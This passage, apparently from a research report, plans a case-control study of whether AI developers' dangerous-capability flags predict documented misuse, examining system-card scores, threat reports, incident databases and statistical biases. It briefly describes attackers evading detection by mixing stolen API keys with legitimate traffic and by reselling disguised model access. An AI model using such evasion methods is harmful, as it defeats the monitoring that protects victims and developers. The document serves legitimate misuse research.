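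The rules for cases should cover incomplete reports. A report naming only "DeepSeek" may not mean the newest version, because Li and colleagues found that people keep using older versions after new ones come out. Assigning the event to the most popular version would bring back the bias towards popular models. It would be safer to leave such reports out of the main analysis, then check how much including them changes the result. The plan also needs a closing date for reports, so that researchers don't stop collecting as soon as the result looks good.

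The people who classify events should not know the scores. One group could remove the names of models and companies from the reports, and two assessors could then independently judge intent, severity and harm area. Other people would record the flags without knowing which versions were cases. Doll and Hill's study lacked this protection.

Blinding will be imperfect because assessors will recognize some famous attacks. The researchers could ask the assessors to guess which model was involved and check whether the results differ when they guess correctly. AI assessors would save time, and in a very small test, Mengesha and colleagues found that one agreed with human assessors about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But an AI assessor's training data may include reports of the attack, so removing the names might not be enough to blind it.

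Blinded assessors also can't correct for differences in how misuse was detected. If a developer watches its flagged models more closely, it will find more misuse of them, and the flags will seem to predict misuse better than they do.

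## Whether comparable capability scores exist

The study needs a flag or a capability score, fixed before release, for every model version it includes. As of December 2026, flags, mainly for biology and chemistry, are on record for the flagship models of a few American companies. Scores are much harder to use because each company runs its own tests in its own way. There seems to be no public dataset of scores that were measured the same way across companies and fixed before release.

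### Flags in the system cards

The obvious source of capability scores is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarises what nine companies had disclosed about tests of their flagship models by 3 June 2026. The table below draws on that edition, on the previous edition for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on Anthropic's summaries of its own later system cards.

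| Model | Date | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2025 | Not flagged | Early warning |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | Flagged (High) | No level assigned |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | November 2025 | No level assigned | No level assigned |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | By June 2026 | Not flagged | Early warning |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | By June 2026 | Flagged (High) | Flagged (High) |
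| Muse Spark (Meta) | By June 2026 | Flagged (high risk) | Not flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | By June 2026 | Flagged (CB-1) | No threshold named |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Flagged (CB-1) | No threshold named |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Flagged (CB-1) | No threshold named |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | Flagged (CB-1) | No threshold named |

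"Early warning" means the model reached Google's "alert threshold", which is lower than the capability level Google considers dangerous. Whether to count an early warning as a flag is a judgement call, and it determines whether the two Google models are flagged in cyber.

In biology, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta flagged all their models in this table, and Google flagged neither of its own. A study of these models would therefore compare Google with the three other companies. If criminals avoided Gemini for an unrelated reason, such as stricter account checks, the flag would appear to predict misuse.

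Smaller and older models add some variation in capability among models from the same company. In 2025, for example, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, complained that Anthropic never explained how it distinguished the two.

Flags also tend to carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as an earlier Opus model after judging that it posed no more biological or chemical risk than Mythos 5. It treated Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 partly because the model was generally more capable than others it had already treated that way. Anthropic explains that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold when the safeguards are already in place. This is sensible for safety, but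 a company's later flags contain little new information, because once it has flagged one model, a researcher could guess the status of its next flagship from the release date alone.

### Companies flag by different rules

Google's reasons for not flagging Gemini 3.1 Pro seem similar to other companies' reasons for flagging their models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google found that the model gave highly accurate and actionable information on biology and chemistry. Google did not flag it because the answers were not novel or complete enough at critical stages to significantly help attackers with low or medium resources. Meta flagged Muse Spark because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to an attack. Anthropic found it hard to be confident either way about Opus 4.7 and applied the protections. Google might well have flagged Gemini under Meta's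 rule.

Some results fit no category. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and the targets were simulated people. If a model counts as flagged whenever its developer cannot show that it is below a threshold, this model should probably count as flagged for manipulation, but Anthropic doesn't say that it is.

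The underlying judgement is informal even at companies that publish a lot. Mowshowitz summarises how Anthropic assesses the main risk categories as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", although he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. Researchers could apply one rule of their own to all the published results, but only if those results were comparable.

### Similar tests, different scores

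The closest thing to a shared test in biology is a set of virology questions from the nonprofit SecureBio, which several companies use in different forms. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 unpublished questions, xAI left out the questions with images, and Google used a single-choice version in 2025.

Companies also count success differently. Anthropic counts only the first attempt on one large cyber benchmark, while OpenAI counts a success in any of twelve attempts on its own hacking challenges. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would on average score 10% under the first rule and about 72% under the second (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). Stein-Perlman reports that the score on Google DeepMind's test of AI research skills rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

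A tester's tools and effort can affect a capability score more than the choice of model does. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same set. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable. These tasks do not test misuse, but developers' cyber tests use similar agents and have the same problem.

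Comparisons over time within one company are not much more reliable. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with AI specialists and asked them to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Seven of the nine participants who answered said they could not have done it without the model. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Mowshowitz quotes results from two other scenarios, in which 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said the same. The shares rose from 78% to 81% and 88%, but the rise is weak evidence about the models because the tasks had changed.

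Even a small update to a test can change how models rank. Anthropic recently revised its version of the virology test to work with newer models' settings, and rescored some older models.

| Model | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Opus 5 scored higher on the old version and Mythos 5 scores higher on the new one. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and both models score far above the expert average. The change in ranking would not affect a study that only records whether a model beats the experts, but using exact scores, as in the model of attackers' choices, would mean counting noise as a difference in capability.

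Some tests no longer separate models. Anthropic has acknowledged that the latest models have saturated nearly all of its capture-the-flag tests, and GPT-5.5 did the same to OpenAI's. The exploitability rating in CVSS had the same weakness, since it was the same for almost every vulnerability.

### The version tested and the version released

A score may come from a slightly different model than the one people use. Anthropic writes that it ran all its catastrophic-risk evaluations on the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but two pages later it says that several biology scores come from an earlier snapshot without safeguards. That snapshot may have been somewhat weaker or stronger than the final model, and it still occasionally refused or underperformed.

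Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, though it described the changes. It also tested the model with and without an extended reasoning mode called Deep Think, and the model scored significantly lower on cyber tests with Deep Think on. Since one version can have two scores, the study's plan would need a rule for choosing between them. The higher score is probably more relevant, because an attacker can switch the mode off.

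Cards can also change after release, so researchers should work from copies saved on the day of release. Anthropic revised the Mythos 5 card on 25 June 2026, about two weeks after publishing it. The revision changed the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low" in one place to match another, and corrected a description of how Anthropic had graded a test. Neither change concerns misuse.

### Models that nobody scored

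The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results from the developers of DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. For GLM 5, the Chinese company Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on a public cyber benchmark, but not as part of a risk assessment. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 without assigning it a risk level. These five of the nine flagship models in the index therefore have no flag status.

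Nobody tested these models, so recording them as unflagged would wrongly group them with models that the developer tested and found below the threshold. This choice can determine the result, as this invented example shows.

| | Misused versions | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 15 |
| Tested and not flagged | 3 | 15 |
| Never scored | 8 | 10 |

If the researchers leave out the unscored models, the odds ratio is (9 × 15) / (3 × 15), or 3.0. It falls to 1.4 if they count those models as unflagged, and rises to 3.4 if they assume that all of them would have been flagged. Leaving out the unscored models also means the study would not cover models from companies that don't publish tests. Several of these companies release open-weight models, which some attackers may prefer.

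### Outside testers

An organisation that tests many companies' models in the same way could solve most of these problems. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. The scores are comparable, but the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, dealt with models already on the market, so the scores were not fixed before release.

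Concordia's separate capability scores are more suitable for this study than its headline Risk Index, which reflects how safely a model behaves as well as what it can do. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low Risk Indices, even though OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 for biology, so a study that used the index as its exposure would put some flagged models in the low-risk group. The capability scores rely on public benchmarks, however, and some models may have been trained on the questions. On knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, the models scored too similarly for the test to be of much use.

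Concordia's scores also can't be combined with the scores developers report. The highest score Concordia reported on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, was 40%. In 2026, Anthropic reported 96% for Opus 4.7 on most of the same challenges. Much of the difference is surely progress, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much comes from different tools and task selection.

The UK government's AI Security Institute may have the best data for the study. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, in cyber, chemistry, biology and several other areas. The institute usually ran each task ten times per model and compared the biology and chemistry results with those of PhD holders. It also tests some models before release, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in cyber. However, it publishes aggregated trends, mostly the best result so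 far, and says the report is not meant for comparing particular models or developers.

The institute could run the comparison itself. Researchers could agree on a cut-off in advance and send the institute a shuffled list of cases and controls. The institute could then return only the odds ratio. No company's scores would become public, though outsiders would have to trust the calculation.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GPT-5.5's biology and cyber capabilities, and OpenAI lists these tests in the model's system card. A study would need results from the same tests for unflagged models and for other companies' models. If results become public only when developers choose to publish them, the data will remain incomplete.

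### Government designations

A government could also provide the flag. The "covered frontier model" designation under the US executive order of June 2026 could apply one rule to all companies, whereas Google and Meta set different thresholds. For the study to use it, the government would have to publish which models it designated, on what date and for which harm area. A designation for general capability would be much less useful than one for cyber or biology alone, because the study analyses each harm area separately.

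Restrictions imposed after release are not a substitute for capability scores. The export controls on Fable 5 came within days of its release in June, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, Sol. A government may restrict a model because of how people have been using it or because someone has broken its safeguards. The restriction would then partly reflect the outcome the study is trying to predict.

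### Scoring old models today

If comparable scores don't exist, researchers could create them by running the same tests on every version in the study. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did this on a modest scale in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They tested up to 22 models from nine organisations, all released in 2024 and 2025, on four benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave. They also measured every model's general knowledge themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures.

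They ran into several common problems. Only five models completed one of the benchmarks, and only 18 completed all of the other three. They dropped one model from a benchmark because 21% of its answers were unreadable. On another benchmark, the share of valid answers ranged from 38.7% to 100%, so how they treated invalid answers could change a model's rank. They also could not fully control which version or host a provider used to answer their requests.

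Open-weight models are the easiest to rescore, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the original weights years later. Once a developer withdraws a version of a closed model, nobody else can test it. Even while a closed model is on sale, outsiders can usually reach only the version with safeguards, which may refuse the most relevant tasks. Testers can train away an open model's refusals. A study that rescored both kinds from the outside would therefore make closed models look less capable than they are.

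Hindsight could also inflate the misused models' scores, because researchers who know how criminals used those models may choose tests that resemble the attacks. To avoid this, one team could choose the tests without seeing the misuse reports, and another could run them without knowing which models are cases.

Better tools can also give an old model abilities that nobody could get from it earlier. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best supporting software available in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic setup. Researchers should therefore test each case and its controls with tools that existed on the date of the misuse event.

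A new score can show whether capability is associated with misuse, but not whether the developer's flag would have been a useful warning, because the developer based the flag on the evidence it had at the time.

### Do the scores measure more than general ability?

Even if researchers obtained comparable scores and found that misused models scored higher, the scores might only reflect general capability. A cheap general benchmark would then predict misuse just as well. One reason to expect this is that Anthropic attributes any cyber skill in Opus 5 to general improvement rather than special training.

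Wang and colleagues examined the same issue for benchmarks of safe behaviour. To test whether a benchmark measures anything beyond general knowledge, they ranked the models on the benchmark, on general knowledge and on a third measure, such as success at customer service tasks. They then removed the part of the benchmark and third-measure rankings that general knowledge could predict, and correlated what was left.

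General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success at the customer service tasks. After adjustment for general knowledge, none of the three widely completed safety benchmarks was significantly associated with task success. The strongest adjusted correlation, 0.72, was between AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, and a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Both measure willingness to help with harm, so their correlation mostly shows that two similar tests agree. Its 95% interval was also wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

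The link with general knowledge depended heavily on the scoring method. In R-Judge, another of the benchmarks, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a standard knowledge test, but accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. R-Judge's official score was even easier to misread. Just as flagging every model gives perfect sensitivity, always answering "unsafe" would give a score of 0.690, which is higher than five of the 21 real models got.

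Scores of this kind can also make a weak model look safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The safest of the 18 models by that measure was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that classified only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe. Dangerous-capability tests have the opposite problem, because a model that refuses a task looks unable to do it.

The results changed as the number of models grew, which is a warning for any study with around 20 cases. The correlation between accuracy on R-Judge's safe records and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. When they later expanded some comparisons to 41 models, the correlation between general knowledge and avoiding blackmail or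 leaks in fictional scenarios went from −0.44 to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance.

These benchmarks test how models behave, so the figures don't apply to dangerous-capability tests, which probably depend more on general ability. Someone should repeat the audit with the virology and cyber tests before using them as the exposure. If a dangerous-capability score correlates with general ability at *ρ*, including both in a regression multiplies the variance of the score's estimated effect by roughly 1 / (1 − *ρ*²). The variance about doubles at a correlation of 0.7 and grows about fivefold at 0.9, so a small study could not separate the score's effect from that of general ability.

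The most informative models would be those whose dangerous capabilities are unusually high or low for their general ability. Opus 4.7 may be one, because Anthropic experimented during training with ways to selectively reduce its cyber skills.

### How errors in the flag change the odds ratio

The inconsistencies between companies count as errors if the study tests whether dangerous capability predicts misuse, because the flag is then an imperfect measurement of capability. If the study tests only whether developers' flags predict misuse, the flag is a historical fact, and the only errors are clerical ones or disputed cases such as Google's early warnings.

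Take the worked example of 20 misused versions, 18 of them flagged, and 40 controls, 24 of them flagged. Assume that these flags are correct, so that the true odds ratio is 6. If a share *p* of a group truly belongs in the flagged category, the share that researchers will record as flagged is, on average,

*a* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*),

where *a* is the share of truly flagged models recorded correctly and *b* is the share of truly unflagged ones recorded correctly. The table applies this formula to the example.

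| Error in recording flags | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| 10% wrong in both groups | 3.3 |
| 20% wrong in both groups | 2.2 |
| A third of flagged cases recorded as unflagged, controls correct | 1.0 |

Equal errors in both groups pull the estimate towards 1 on average, as in the example from Wacholder and colleagues. In a single small study, chance can still push it the other way. Even so, a weak association in a study with known, equal errors is a reason to suspect that the true association is stronger.

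Unequal errors are more dangerous. In the last row, they erase a strong association. Such errors could occur if misuse reports named only a model family and researchers assigned many of the events to older, unflagged versions.

Unequal errors can also create an association. Suppose that flags are unrelated to misuse, and that 12 of the 20 cases and 24 of the 40 controls are flagged. Researchers then reread only the misused models' system cards more closely, find hints of danger, and reclassify four of the eight unflagged cases as flagged. The odds ratio rises from 1 to (16 × 16) / (4 × 24), or about 2.7. The people recording flags should therefore not know which models are cases.

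Blinding won't remove every difference in how cases and controls are flagged. If the companies that never test their models also make the models that criminals favour, capable cases will lack a flag more often than capable controls, and the odds ratio will be too low. Comparing models from the same developer would help, but many developers have given all their recent flagships the same status.

If researchers know the error rates, they can reverse the calculation. The true share is

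*p* = (recorded share + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

With 10% errors in both groups, the recorded shares in the example are 82% for cases and 58% for controls, and the formula recovers the true 90% and 60%. To estimate the error rates, researchers could have an outside tester score a random sample of versions using a single method and compare the results with the developers' flags.

But the correction is very sensitive to those estimates. If the researchers assumed an error rate of 15% instead of 10%, the corrected odds ratio would be 14 instead of 6. At 18%, the formula would count every misused model as flagged, and the odds ratio would be infinite. With so few cases, reporting results for a range of plausible error rates would be better than publishing a single corrected figure.

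## Whether documented misuse can be traced to particular models

Researchers also need to know which model versions people misused. Developers, journalists and governments have documented many incidents of misuse, particularly in hacking, fraud and covert political influence, but they rarely say which version was involved. Most of these incidents therefore can't serve as cases yet, although the developers probably have the missing information in their logs.

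### Developers' threat reports

The most detailed accounts come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which report regularly on people they have caught misusing their models. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious activity through its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Google can also draw on its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for other companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines Mandiant's investigations with evidence from Gemini, Google's own model.

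Some cases start with a tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account, probably Russian, that wrote propaganda about African politics. OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta, which later removed the Facebook pages involved. Misuse is more likely to be discovered if it leaves traces in places that other people already monitor.

Developers then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents "the most notable and novel threat activity" the company has found and warns that the cases are not typical. Choosing cases for their novelty makes sense for warning other companies but is a poor way to select them for a study, because the first attack of a new kind may well depend on a new and more capable model. A collection of novel attacks could therefore contain too many flagged versions.

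The reports usually name a product or a family of models. OpenAI's case studies generally refer to ChatGPT or "our models". Anthropic's September report names the families involved (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) once for the whole report, though it identifies Opus 5 in one biology case. Google mostly writes "Gemini", but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) gives exact model names for two pieces of malware that queried a model while running.

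One program was experimental and requested the "latest" release of Gemini 1.5 Flash. That label points to whichever release is newest, so the version used depended on the date. The program could not yet break into a network, and would fail most severity thresholds anyway. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used the other program against Ukraine to collect documents. That program relied on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

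The Ukrainian example comes closest to a complete case, with an attacker, a target, an approximate date and an exact model. But the flag is probably missing, because the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results even for Alibaba's 2026 flagship, and an older, smaller Qwen model is unlikely to have any.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also published the largest analysis of misuse so far, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observed actions.

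Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

People may have been using Claude for more dangerous work, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at finding riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, that alone would have been enough to produce the whole increase. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that the 832 accounts are only those banned accounts for which investigators had enough detail to assess the techniques. If investigators wrote fuller summaries later in the year, that could also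 have contributed to the rise by changing the mix of accounts.

The analysis finds no meaningful difference in risk among people who used Claude through the chat interface, through the programming tool Claude Code or directly through the API. It does not break the results down by model version. For a case-control study, the 832 accounts therefore show only that people misuse Claude for hacking.

If the data included the model version and date for each account, researchers could compare versions from one company under broadly similar monitoring, which would remove many of the differences between companies. They could check whether the riskier accounts used the more capable versions, and whether the rise from 33% to 56% followed particular releases. They would also need the number of active accounts for each version, to adjust for how much each version was used. Anthropic has not named a cyber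 threshold for most of its models, so the comparison would have to use capability scores instead of flags.

Even then, not every banned account would count as a case. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the risk score together, so an account can score highly without an identified victim. One of their examples is an inexperienced user who accidentally builds a working attack tool, which would not count as misuse in this study. Accounts also may not be independent. Anthropic's September report describes two linked Iranian surveillance units that ran 16 accounts between them. Counting those as 16 separate events would make the results look far more certain than they are.

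### Public incident databases

Two public databases cover all developers. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit news stories. In October 2025, it contained 1,200 incidents drawn from 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other, a monitor that also collects news reports.

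Neither source was designed to identify model versions. One entry in the monitor, OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), records a Google report on attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026 as a single incident. Its AI-generated summary mentions stolen passwords, attacks on software suppliers and extortion, but doesn't name a model. A researcher who counted the entry as one event would miss most of the attacks it covers, and would count some of them twice if they also used Google's report.

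The databases are still useful for finding events that developers have not reported, but researchers would have to check the original news stories, court documents or security reports for the model version. This would probably work best for criminal cases, in which investigators may have recovered the suspect's conversations with a model.

News reports also arrive late. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents involving self-driving cars and found that reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event. If misuse of language models takes as long to surface, a study that stopped collecting reports in December 2026 would miss much of the misuse of models released that autumn. Newer versions are more likely to carry a flag, so the missing reports would make flags look less closely related to misuse than they are. The study should leave out events from about the last six months before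 its closing date, or collect reports for longer.

### Separating reporting, use and harm

A rise in documented incidents may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both try to separate these explanations with methods from epidemiology. The underlying relationship is

documented events = use × misuse per unit of use × share of misuse that somebody documents.

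Mengesha and colleagues estimate how use and harm changed between two periods, then sort the result into four categories. If use and harm per use are both rising, the problem is "escalating". If use is rising but harm per use is falling, it is "mitigating", which fits their estimates for chatbots and self-harm. If use is falling but harm per use is rising, it is "concentrating", and if both are falling, it is "receding". They recommend giving no answer when experts' estimates of a quantity span more than a factor of 100.

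They work with trends partly because a constant bias cancels out. If journalists report one event in fifty in both years, the number of reports still rises in proportion to the number of events. A case-control study of flags doesn't have this advantage, because it compares different models instead of different years. Choosing controls in proportion to use, as an earlier section suggested, removes the first term in the formula. That leaves misuse per unit of use multiplied by the share documented, and the study can't separate the two without outside information.

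Better information is available on self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report collisions, and also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile and check counts based on press reports against official ones. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to estimate use from the popularity of open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and adjust for media attention with Google search data. They concluded that no statistical model of this kind can measure risk by itself, and that panels of experts should interpret the results. Experts could judge whether deepfake fraud is spreading, but they could hardly supply the model version missing from the record of each event.

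### Reporting laws

New laws require some developers to report serious incidents, but these laws will probably add few cases to the public record. Mengesha and colleagues compared the reporting rules as of May 2026.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report | Public reports required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models; developers and users of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | No |
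| California's SB-53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as California | No |

In the EU, reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, while reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, and nobody is required to combine them. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The two American laws are narrower. An ordinary scam or propaganda campaign would not reach their threshold for catastrophic harm, and the security breaches and loss of control they also cover aren't misuse in themselves. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI.

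The authorities could still help without publishing the reports. The EU's AI Office, for example, could release only the total numbers of reported misuse events for flagged and unflagged versions. It would have to ask developers for the version involved, the date of the event and the amount of use, much as California collects miles driven alongside collisions. The Act already requires developers to monitor their models after release but doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so each company could count differently.

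### Events with an unknown model, or several

Even careful investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" while secretly sending customers' requests to a different model. If questioned by police, a criminal who bought this access would have honestly named the wrong model.

Stolen access need not hide which model was used, but it can make misuse harder to notice. One activist hacker attacked European political organisations for a month using only API keys (the codes that give a program access to a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic could tell from its logs which version handled the requests, but the hacker mixed them with the real owners' traffic, which made them harder to spot.

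Many operations also use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that this was becoming more common. The account that wrote propaganda about Africa, for instance, used both ChatGPT and images that appeared to come from Gemini. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, but the finished platform runs on a local model. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban had no effect on the platform.

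The rule for counting these events can change the result. In this invented example, 8 of 20 misuse events involve only a flagged model, 2 involve only an unflagged one, and 10 involve one of each. As in the earlier worked example, 24 of 40 controls are flagged.

| Counting rule | Flagged | Not flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the flagged model when there are two | 18 | 2 | 6.0 |
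| Count every model | 18 | 12 | 1.0 |

Researchers who rely on threat reports could end up following the first rule without meaning to. A developer knows in detail how its own model was used in an operation but may know little or nothing about the other models involved. If the developers that publish reports are also the ones that flag their models, the flagged model will usually be the one recorded.

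### Open-weight models and missing logs

When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer receives no logs and can't ban the user. Others learn about it only if the user makes a mistake, the police seize the computer, or the attack software contains the model's name.

Documented misuse cannot always be traced to a particular model, as a Chinese influence operation shows. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found posts online that matched the report but did not appear to come from its models. The person's other reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models, but it is unclear whether those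 models wrote the posts.

The public knows about this campaign only because one of its staff asked ChatGPT for help with a report. If researchers counted the campaign as misuse of ChatGPT, they would attribute it to a model that refused to plan it and only edited the report afterwards. If they left it out, they would lose an event that probably involved open-weight models.

### When most misuse goes undocumented

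People may have misused a version even if no misuse is documented. Suppose that people have misused 40 of 100 models. The flag has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 60%, so it covers 36 of the 40 misused models and 24 of the other 60. Suppose also that only 30% of the misused models appear in a report, and that flagged and unflagged ones are equally likely to appear. On average, the records would then show the following.

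| | Documented misuse | No documented misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10.8 | 49.2 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 1.2 | 38.8 | 40 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The apparent sensitivity is still 90% (10.8 / 12). But the group without documented misuse now includes 28 models that people did misuse, and 25.2 of those are flagged. These are wrongly counted as false alarms, so the apparent specificity falls to 38.8 / 88, or about 44%.

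The next table shows the same 100 models with different levels of documentation. The risk ratio is the share of flagged models with documented misuse divided by the same share for unflagged models.

| Share of misused models documented | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged models with documented misuse | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 13.5 | 6 |
| 50% | 90% | 48% | 30% | 8.1 | 6 |
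| 30% | 90% | 44% | 18% | 7.1 | 6 |
| 10% | 90% | 41% | 6% | 6.3 | 6 |

The apparent positive predictive value falls the most, from 60% to 18% when only 30% of the misused models are on record. Although 60% of the flagged models had attracted misuse, a critic could use the 18% figure to argue that most flags are pointless.

The risk ratio doesn't change, because missing reports shrink both shares by the same factor. Researchers can estimate it by drawing controls from all available versions, including those with documented misuse, which is a good reason to sample AI models this way.

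The effect on specificity is large here because misuse is common. In Allodi and Massacci's study, only 2.6% of vulnerabilities were on Symantec's list. If people had misused the same share of models, the apparent specificity would be about 59% instead of 60%. The higher base rate is more realistic for AI models, at least if minor misuse counts. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a comment on Google's September 2026 threat report that all threat actors can now be assumed to use AI in some way. People have probably misused nearly every popular model at least once, so a study with a low severity threshold would mostly measure which misuse people had noticed.

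### When documentation depends on the flag

Missing reports distort the risk ratio more if misuse of flagged models and misuse of unflagged models have different chances of being documented. The apparent risk ratio is then the true one multiplied by *d*₁/*d*₀, where *d*₁ is the share of misused flagged models whose misuse is documented and *d*₀ is the same share for unflagged models. Both examples in the next table have 60 flagged and 40 unflagged models.

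| | Misused: flagged, not flagged | Documented: flagged, not flagged | True risk ratio | Apparent risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged models watched more closely | 24, 16 | 12, 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Flagged models rarely named in reports | 36, 4 | 3, 2 | 6 | 1 |

In the first row, people misuse the same share of both groups, but the records show four times as much misuse among flagged models. This could easily happen, because developers that flag their models tend to run classifiers on them, and a classifier that blocks a dangerous request also alerts investigators. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic used their findings to improve its detection of the riskiest users, so its future reports should contain more of these users. The developers of many unflagged or untested models publish no threat reports, and people who run those models locally leave nothing to detect.

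The second row shows the opposite problem, which today's public records might produce. If malware contains a model's exact name, researchers can identify the version even if the developer never investigates. OpenAI and Anthropic investigate a lot of misuse, but a study can't use their cases if the reports leave out the version. The study could therefore include an open-weight model with no flag after a single attack, yet exclude dozens of attacks that used flagged models.

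If developers released the versions, the first problem would probably become the more serious one. Researchers could reduce it by comparing versions from the same company, or by using only misuse that victims, police or outside security firms discovered. The second approach would exclude many cases, including most of the 832 accounts.

They could also estimate how many misused versions are missing by comparing two lists, a technique epidemiologists call capture-recapture. If developers identified 12 misused versions and outside investigators identified 10, with 6 on both lists, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The lists contain 16 versions between them, so about four would be missing. The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, but companies and investigators share leads, as Meta did with OpenAI. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate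 would also leave out misuse that neither group can see, such as most misuse of local models.

### Harm areas with enough cases

Recent reports contain enough events for a study in three areas, provided that developers add the versions.

| Harm area | Recently documented | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 832 banned accounts, and at least six groups in Anthropic's September report | Few named versions and inconsistent flags |
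| Influence operations | About 17 operations in reports from 2026 | Most reached few people |
| Fraud | At least three scam networks in OpenAI's 2026 reports | Losses are hard to verify |
| Biology | Five cases, all from Anthropic | No established intent to harm |
| Chemistry | None in these reports | No outcome to study |

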